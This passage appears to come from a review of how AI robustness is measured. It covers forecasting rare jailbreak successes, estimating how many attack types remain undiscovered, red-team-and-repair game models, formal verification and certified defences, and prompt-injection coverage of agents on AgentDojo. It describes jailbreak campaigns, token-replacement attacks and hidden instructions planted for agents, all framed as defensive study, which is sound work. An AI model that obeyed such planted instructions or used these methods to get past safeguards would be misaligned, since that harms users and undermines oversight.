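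Testers who adapt to the model's answers cannot count each prompt as an independent trial either. An expert who writes 100 prompts, each in response to the last answer, has run one campaign. Automated attackers can also become repetitive. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking model became more successful over 12 rounds in each of three runs, while the spread of its prompts for a given harmful behaviour shrank by 37 to 39 per cent. Part of that decline came from changes in the prompts' length. A later round may therefore cover a narrower range of attacks than the first, even if many of its prompts succeed.

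### Forecasting from near misses

A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a failed prompt may have come to working. Since a chatbot's answers vary, a tester can send the same prompt many times and measure how often it succeeds. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) with 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

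In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures that testing has not yet produced. They measure how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to succeed, then extrapolate from the most dangerous ones to the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. The extrapolation relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods.

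As a simplified example, suppose the best of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts and the best of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then succeed in about 1.7 per cent of attempts, although no prompt in the original test came near that rate. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities instead of two.

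To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst prompt's success probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts.

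If each of n prompts is sent once, and prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

An attacker who retries the same request can have a high chance of eventually succeeding even if no single prompt works reliably. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* (2026) estimates this risk by fitting a curve to the success probabilities of different requests. From 100 samples, it predicts the share of requests that will succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

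Other methods measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. For example, if a harmful answer has probability 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the copy, 500 samples from the copy will include about 50 such answers. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, which gives 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The tester must be able to run an altered copy and compute the probability of each answer under both versions, so an outsider who can only send queries cannot use this method. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* extrapolates from a version of the model with its refusals removed, but the pattern it relies on may not hold for other models or behaviours.

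These forecasts can warn a developer that a clean result will not last. They are much less useful as a guarantee against evasion, because Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. Their largest forecasts also cover only about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Angell and colleagues found that small, harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

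### Counting what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey insects in a rainforest, because their sample never includes every species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs. Each input is like a captured insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the code or the bug it triggers.

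The simplest estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of species that have turned up exactly once. If n tests have found f₁ such species, the probability that the next test finds a new one is about f₁/n. To see why, we can remove one test at random and treat it as the next one. Its species is new to the remaining tests if and only if it turned up once in all n tests, which happens with probability f₁/n.

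Suppose testers send 10,000 random prompts to a chatbot, sort the successful jailbreaks into types, and find 40 types that each occurred only once. The next prompt then has about a 0.4 per cent chance of revealing a new type. The statistician Anne Chao developed a common estimate of how many types remain undiscovered, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once (here 40) and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 20, the formula suggests that at least 40 types remain.

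Testers can also use these estimates when no bug has appeared. If they track code paths and every bug would show up as a new path, the next test is no more likely to find a bug than to find a new path. Böhme tried the estimators on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates became more accurate as testing went on, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results, which violates the usual assumption of independent draws.

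Estimators such as Good-Turing give only weak guarantees about very rare failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adapts the Good-Turing method to another problem and gives a bound on its error. With 10,000 independent samples and 95 per cent confidence, the estimate could still be wrong by about 5 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one in a million would take about 26 trillion samples. Typical errors are smaller than the bound, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* reports estimators that usually beat Good-Turing. But Good-Turing gives an estimate of zero whenever no kind of result has occurred exactly once, even if some kinds have yet to be found.

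The estimates also cover only what the same method of testing could find. If a fuzzer never writes Morse code, its data can't be used to estimate how many Morse code jailbreaks exist. It is also harder to decide what counts as a species for jailbreaks than for code paths. Two testers might disagree about whether a story about a grandmother who makes explosives and one about a chemistry teacher belong to the same species, and f₁ would depend on how they were counted.

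Red teamers have made little use of these methods so far. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published classifications of language-model errors give only the final number of categories, such as 17 from more than 10,000 failures, not how that number grew as failures accumulated. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does plot discovery against effort, as the share of harmful goals achieved after each number of strategies. For each goal, testers try strategies in turn and record the first that works. The curve stops at the testers' limit on strategies, so a goal they haven't achieved by then may need only one more.

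Another ecological method, capture-recapture, estimates a total by comparing what independent observers find. If one red team finds 40 types of jailbreak, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's types. If it has also found half of all types, there are about 100, and both teams have missed about 30. But if both teams favour the same easy attacks, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

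*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong, using missing log entries instead of jailbreaks. The experiment used two incomplete logs and a record of the system's final state to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the two logs alone, it did so in only 10, because both logs lost entries in the same outages. In a simulation, a modest dependence between the sources cut the share of intervals containing the true number from about 95 to 19 per cent. The intervals barely widened, so their width did not reveal the error. Two red teams that have read the same papers on jailbreaking could easily be dependent in this way. Theodoro cites one use of the method to judge how complete a language model's security audits of web applications are, which is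 similar to red teaming but looks for flaws in websites.

### When every attack gets fixed but some always remain

The discussion so far covers a model that doesn't change during testing. In practice, developers repair the model when they find an attack. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study whether repeated testing and repair can eventually deal with every attack.

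They start with a fixed set of N attacks. In each round, every unfixed attack has at least a probability ε of being found, whatever happened before. Developers fix everything that testers report, and later updates never undo a fix. A particular attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the probability that any attack survives is at most

N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

The chance that any attack remains unfixed shrinks towards zero, so the developers will almost surely fix every attack in a finite time. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1 per cent, 991 rounds are enough to give a 95 per cent chance of fixing them all.

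For a fixed ε, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N, but a large N can force ε to be tiny. If 10⁹⁴ prompts all worked as attacks and testers could report a million per round, the chance ε that they could guarantee for every attack would be at most 10⁻⁸⁸. Fixing the attacks one by one would take far too long. Repairs that each fix a whole family of attacks need far fewer rounds. If each round tests one of 1,000 attacks at random, fixing them individually takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If those attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 29.

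The result changes if the set of attacks keeps growing, for example because the chatbot accepts longer conversations. Suppose attackers gain two new attacks a day and developers fix one, starting with the oldest. The hundredth attack gets fixed on day 100, and every attack is eventually fixed. But on day 100, 100 of the 200 attacks still work, and the backlog grows every day. Majumdar and Chavan prove that their conditions guarantee that testing eventually covers each attack in a growing set, and all attacks up to any fixed length, but not that it covers the whole set at any one time.

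Even for a fixed set, developers cannot use the theorem to work out when they have finished unless they know N and a reliable value for ε, and an attack that no tester would think of has an ε of zero. Fixes do not always last either, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, as Majumdar and Chavan note.

The rest of their model asks whether a defender can make attacks not worth looking for. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. Here the defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses, m, and how fast to repair them after an attack, μ. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend on searching. If the attacker gains v for each day an attack works, pays c for each unit of effort, and finds weaknesses at a rate r per unit, searching is not worthwhile when

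m × μ ≥ vr/c.

Suppose the attacker gains $1,000 a day, each unit of effort costs $100, and r is 0.01 a day, so that vr/c is 0.1. A defender who takes 20 days on average to find a weakness must repair successful attacks within half a day on average, or within a day if finding a weakness takes 10 days. The defender may also decide that deterrence would cost more than the attacks, and accept some of them.

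This gives a defender a reason to test even if testing can't cover every attack. The reason is strongest for attacks whose value depends on how long they keep working, such as a way to send spam through someone else's chatbot. But if one successful jailbreak gives an attacker complete instructions for a weapon, the attacker keeps them however quickly the developer repairs the model.

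## Formal verification: complete coverage of a stated region

A statistical bound limits how often a model fails on inputs drawn at random, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. For a neural network, the requirement is usually that no input in a stated region gets the wrong output. A successful proof covers every input in the region, however the attacker chooses one.

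### A proof for two neurons

Suppose a small network in a smoke detector takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The alarm sounds if the score y = h₁ − h₂ is positive. With readings of 6 and 4, the units give 10 and 2, so the score is 8 and the alarm sounds.

An attacker who wants to silence the alarm can shift each reading by up to 1. Then x₁ is between 5 and 7, and x₂ is between 3 and 5. Their sum is between 8 and 12, and their difference is between 0 and 4. ReLU changes neither range, because neither contains a negative number. The score is therefore at least 8 − 4 = 4, so the attack is impossible. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in the region. Researchers call the method interval bound propagation. For a bigger network, a program applies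 it layer by layer.

The ranges can become too wide. If the attacker can shift each reading by up to 3, the sum is between 4 and 16 and the difference is between −4 and 8, which ReLU turns into 0 to 8. The method now gives a score between −4 and 16, so it can't rule out a silent alarm. But a score of −4 is impossible, because it would need a sum of 4, which requires x₁ = 3, and a difference of 8, which requires x₁ = 9. The method includes that score because the intervals don't record that both units use the same x₁.

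Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is on, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit is off, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 6 because both readings are at least 3.

The score is positive either way, so the alarm always sounds. With a shift of up to 5, the attacker can leave x₁ at 6 and lower x₂ to −1. The units then give 5 and 7, the score is −2, and the alarm does not sound.

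A verifier is sound if it never certifies a region that contains an attack. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the region safe or finds a counterexample. Intervals alone are sound but incomplete, as the shift of 3 showed. Adding the case split makes the method complete.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Splitting on a unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. Good verifiers avoid most of this splitting by using branch and bound. They compute bounds first, split on a unit only if the bounds are too loose, then repeat this for each half. They also use bounds that are tighter than intervals because they keep some record of how the units depend on the same inputs.

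Probably no verification method is fast for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks and proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but a fast general method for finding counterexamples or ruling them out would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

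The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. One condition might be "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. With one such unit per condition, the outputs sum to 0 exactly when every condition holds, and a few more units can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes the sum 0 can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

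Until recently, researchers could support stronger lower bounds with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered on their complexity theory blog in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Lower bounds on verification that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support. NP-completeness never depended on it, and as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation does not establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

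The refutation does not make verifiers faster in practice either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is still enormous for large n. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of two versions tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

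NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. But some networks are probably hard to verify by design, such as those with the undetectable backdoors described earlier. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, so they may report "unknown" for a region that is safe.

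### The 2026 verification contest

Research groups compare their verifiers each year in a contest called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 reported the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

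The 94 per cent does not mean that verifiers can handle 94 per cent of the networks people use. Proposers often pick problems that are hard for current tools but within reach. One set used small vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as most language models. These had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The proposers discarded images for which a simple attack or a simple proof worked. The largest network in the track, with 138 million parameters, had only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel.

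Verifiers do best on networks with few inputs. The aircraft system that Katz's group studied in 2017 takes five numbers and advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Some of its properties originally took days to check, and the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each. With so few inputs, a proof can sometimes cover every input the network will encounter. One set of problems, on controllers with two to six inputs, requires a proof over the controller's whole operating range, whereas most image problems cover only small changes to a given image.

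Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The competition's winner gave one incorrect result, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and a tool still in early development gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof that no other tool can refute would therefore earn full points. To catch such errors, some problems contain hidden counterexamples, and others are 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will one day have to output their proofs, which would let a separate program check each step.

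Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary can fall on one side in the proof and on the other when the network runs.

### Certifying with noise

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, scales to larger networks because it does not depend on their internal structure. Its guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to the original classifier.

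Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the image to change the vote. If a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, R is therefore about 1.16.

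The attacker's budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Each value is a brightness from 0 to 1. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 1.16 would let an attacker change all 3,072 values by about 5 brightness levels out of 255.

The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary lies at distance R from the image and every wrong answer is on the far side. Ninety-nine per cent of the noisy copies land on the near side. If the attacker moves the image to the boundary, half of the copies land on the far side and the vote is tied. The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the attacker has to move the image at least as far for any other arrangement of wrong answers.

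The defender has to estimate p from a sample. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that p is above 0.99, so R is at least 1.16. If 2,995 copies all get the same answer, p is above 0.999 with the same confidence, but the lower bound on R rises only to 1.55.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified robustness, points out that the guarantee is therefore statistical. But it is much stronger against attackers than a bound on the failure rate, because only the defender's noise is drawn at random. The attacker can pick the worst change within the radius, and the guarantee still holds at the stated confidence.

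### Certified accuracy on images

Another approach limits how quickly a network's output can change. If moving the input by some distance never moves the score by more than K times that distance, and the score is 0.3 above the point where the answer changes, no attack smaller than 0.3/K can succeed. K is called a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an easy upper bound on K, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certified distance tiny. Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a constant of 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales networks of this kind to two billion parameters.

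Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and that provably keep that label under any change of the stated size. The table gives recent results, with the size of the change in brightness levels out of 255. In Ladner and colleagues' results, every value can change by the stated amount, while in Hu and colleagues' results, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000.

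| Images | Change covered | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | Each value by up to 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance of 36 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
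| CIFAR-10 | Distance of 108 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance of 36 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance of 255 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The second row is for the region mentioned at the start, which contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants of each picture. For roughly one test picture in three, a proof covers all of those variants.

Some of the missing certificates are due to the verifier rather than the network. A wider version of the network in the first row had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3 per cent, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 14.3 per cent of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Its true accuracy under attack could therefore be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. The range for the narrower network is 66.0 to 72.6 per cent, so either network could be the more robust one.

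Smoothing can do better on large pictures if a statistical guarantee is enough, but it requires running the model many times for every picture. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures against changes of up to 127 levels, whereas Hu and colleagues certified 41.2 per cent against changes of up to only 36 levels.

Certification often reduces ordinary accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained their largest ImageNet network for a distance of 255 instead of 36, its accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from 57 to 41 per cent. But *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that there may be no fundamental trade-off. The CIFAR-10 results give this some support, because Hu and colleagues raised both ordinary and certified accuracy by using a larger network and extra artificial training pictures.

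### What researchers have certified for language

Language models are harder to verify because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a proof needs a more structured region than all texts up to some length, such as all texts that fit a given pattern. It also argues that a limit on how quickly the output can change suits language models badly, because they need to react sharply to small differences. For example, inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

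One set of problems in the contest deals with questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each question into 30 numbers, and a tiny network with 128 hidden units classifies them. To build the region, the proposers reworded each question in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the larger model that produced the numbers.

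Researchers have also proved properties of parts of larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies where attention goes in single early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Attention is how the model weighs earlier words. The certificates do not cover the model's output text.

The closest thing to a certificate against jailbreaks adapts smoothing to text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make many copies of a prompt, randomly remove tokens from all but a fixed part of each copy, and combine the model's answers.

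As a simplified example, suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 20 of them at random, and the model refuses 95 per cent of the copies. If the attacker replaces two tokens, 64 per cent of copies contain neither replacement, so the attacker can influence at most 36 per cent. The model still refuses at least 59 per cent of copies, so the majority vote is still to refuse. If the attacker replaces four tokens, only 40 per cent of copies are unaffected, so a majority for refusal is no longer guaranteed, even if the model originally refused every copy.

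Cheng and colleagues reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Meta's open model Llama-3 from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while keeping 94.1 per cent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 per cent was measured in tests, whereas the certificate covers only changes to a limited number of tokens. It does not cover an attacker who turns the request into a story or translates it, because that changes nearly every token.

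An earlier defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters instead. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks become steadily less successful as more characters change. The paper makes the weaker assumption that an attack fails with at least a stated probability after that many changes, and estimates the probability from two known kinds of attack. A new kind of attack that survives more changes would not satisfy this assumption, so the certificate would not apply to it.

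### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may harm it. Their main point is that a certificate shows only that a classifier gives the same answer for nearby inputs, not that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a speed limit, that wrong answer may be certified. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would get a certificate for all of them.

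This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a certificate on a live input as a sign that the input is clean. It does not undermine certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers on test images with known labels, so a classifier that always answered "cat" would score only 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. If a model has a certified accuracy of 66 per cent, an attacker who stays within the limit can fool it on at most about 34 per cent of randomly chosen pictures, but an attacker who can choose the starting picture will choose one from that 34 per cent.

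Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker may make a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. Rotating a picture slightly can change thousands of values by a lot. The choice of distance also matters. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a certificate for a straight-line distance of 108 levels covers a change of 108 to one value, or a change of just under 2 to every value. ImageNet pictures have more values, often 150,528. Changing each by one level, which nobody would notice, produces a distance of 388, outside even the larger ImageNet region in the table. This is the strongest part of their case, because the regions that researchers can certify are often smaller than the changes people would overlook.

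Cullen and colleagues' claim that certificates can help attackers is less convincing. An attacker can use the certified radius to rule out places to search, which saves time, but this does not create new attacks. They suggest showing certificates only to trusted users, which would be an easy precaution. They also predict that the word "guarantee" will make companies complacent. That is plausible, but they cite no study in which it happened.

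*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* defends certificates on the grounds that they end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. This is true within the certified region, because no later attack can overturn a correct proof. The same paper treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A model that fails this requirement is unsafe, but meeting it does not rule out attacks outside the region. On that view, a certificate is useful evidence about one threat model, which is compatible with most of what Cullen and colleagues argue.

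### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much larger role for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their programme has three parts: a model of the world that describes the effects of the AI system's actions, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification. They want developers of sufficiently capable or risky systems to carry the burden of proof, and point out that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards.

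The best argument for the programme is that its guarantees would cover attacks that no red team has thought of. Proofs may also become much easier to produce. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small program can check it, so a developer could use an AI system to write the proof without trusting that system. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Vibecheck's second place suggests that AI can also speed up work on the verifiers themselves.

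However, a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody knows how to write one for harmful language. A rule against explaining explosives would have to separate a bomb recipe from a chemistry lesson, and the same paragraph might help both a mining engineer and a terrorist. A developer could train a classifier to recognise harmful text and use that classifier as the specification. The proof would then show that the chatbot never writes anything the classifier marks as harmful, but attackers might be able to fool the classifier.

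Supporters can reply that much of the harm from AI systems happens through actions, which are easier to specify than language. Rules such as "Never transfer more than €1,000 without a person's approval" or a limit on the pressure in a tank are exact enough to prove something about. A specification can also forbid some harmless actions to be sure of stopping the harmful ones. The guarantee would then hold whatever prompt injection the attacker used, as long as the model of the world included every route to the forbidden outcome.

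This reply works well for an agent that moves money or runs a chemical plant. It is much weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the harm comes from what a person does with the answer. To rule out that harm by proof, the developer would need either a specification of dangerous text or a world model that could predict what each reader would do.

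## Experiments on coverage measures and on defences that had passed their tests

Developers cannot yet prove that a chatbot never writes harmful text, so they have to rely on tests. Experiments can show how reliable those tests are. Some researchers measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a model, then check whether more thorough sets find more faults. Others attack defences that have already passed their developers' tests.

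### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, in most of the neural-network systems they examined, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons, the network's basic computing units. They therefore proposed measuring test coverage by counting the neurons activated instead of the lines of code run.

Each neuron turns its inputs into one number, and the tester treats it as activated if that number is above a threshold t. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

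coverage = (number of neurons with an output above t on at least one test) / (number of neurons).

Pei and colleagues give the example of a network of eight neurons that tells cars from faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8. If a picture of a face then activated two more, coverage would rise to 7/8.

A network may go wrong on rare combinations of features, such as a face with a red nose, that a random sample of pictures will probably miss. DeepXplore therefore alters pictures to activate unused neurons. It also looks for pictures that get different answers from several networks trained for the same task. If one driving network turns right and the others turn left, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to work out the correct answer by hand. Across 15 networks, the program took about a second on average to find an error. In one case, a slightly darker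 picture of a road made a driving network steer into a guardrail.

Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss an obvious fault. In the two-neuron smoke detector from the discussion of formal verification, a single test with readings of 6 and 4 activates both neurons, so coverage is 100 per cent, and the alarm sounds as it should. Readings of 6 and −1 also activate both neurons, but the alarm fails to sound.

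### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

DeepXplore tried to activate new neurons and find errors at the same time, so its success does not show that coverage helped. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that this success probably came from the search for errors. Coverage measures divide a network's possible internal states into small cells. Adversarial examples turn up in cells of every kind, whereas natural inputs occupy few of them. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find some wherever it looks.

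Li and colleagues also tried natural inputs and, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network misclassified. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes this finding, but it uses a different measure, which compares the combinations of values in two sets of data. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) objects to counting misclassified inputs, because many of them may fail for the same reason, and instead groups failures by likely cause before comparing test sets.

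Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They altered sets of 100 pictures with two standard attacks, which they modified to activate more neurons as well as cause errors. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks that read digits, recognised objects or steered cars. They then compared each set's coverage with the share of its pictures that the network got wrong.

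There were 64 correlations, one for each combination of two attacks, eight networks and four thresholds. Of these, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher). Both came from a ten-layer network for reading digits. A five-layer network of the same kind gave weak negative correlations in the same settings.

However, the attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average with no reward for coverage, but only 35 per cent of the time with the largest reward. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding coverage can make a search worse at finding errors. It does not quite show that a high-coverage test set is a bad one, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that the measure is useless.

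*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compares a more elaborate kind of coverage with the share of adversarial examples in 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, all built for one image classifier. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage.

The same tests can also give high coverage or almost none, depending on the threshold, set between 0 and 1, at which a neuron counts as activated. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' eight networks, the unaltered pictures activated an average of 86 per cent of neurons at a threshold of 0, but about 1 per cent at 0.75.

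### Newer measures and language models

NLC, a coverage measure introduced in 2023, has no threshold and rises as the neurons' outputs vary more from test to test. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that extra tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

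NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the score is 100 if the outputs of 10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

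Most of this research used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested several coverage measures on transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures mostly reflected whether inputs were new. Using coverage to guide the search increased the number of adversarial examples slightly, by 4.56 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 per cent according to its introduction.

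The measures were better at detecting variety. They responded as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the inputs became more diverse, and in 30 when the inputs came from more categories. A tester could reasonably use them to notice that a thousand prompts are nearly all alike, but not to certify that a varied set has found the attacks.

### Counting attack techniques

A tester can count kinds of attack instead of neurons. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) do this for prompt injection in *AUTOPI*, using a list of six classes of attack divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their program, AutoPI, can try every sub-technique on the list. They define technique coverage as the share of the list for which at least one attack worked.

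They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks, such as sending messages or paying bills, while reading material that contains hidden instructions. The full set has 949 scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Damianakis and Psounis also ran other attack programs, two of which had training beforehand:

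| Attack program | Trained beforehand | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | No | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, going through the list | No | 42.9% | 31 |

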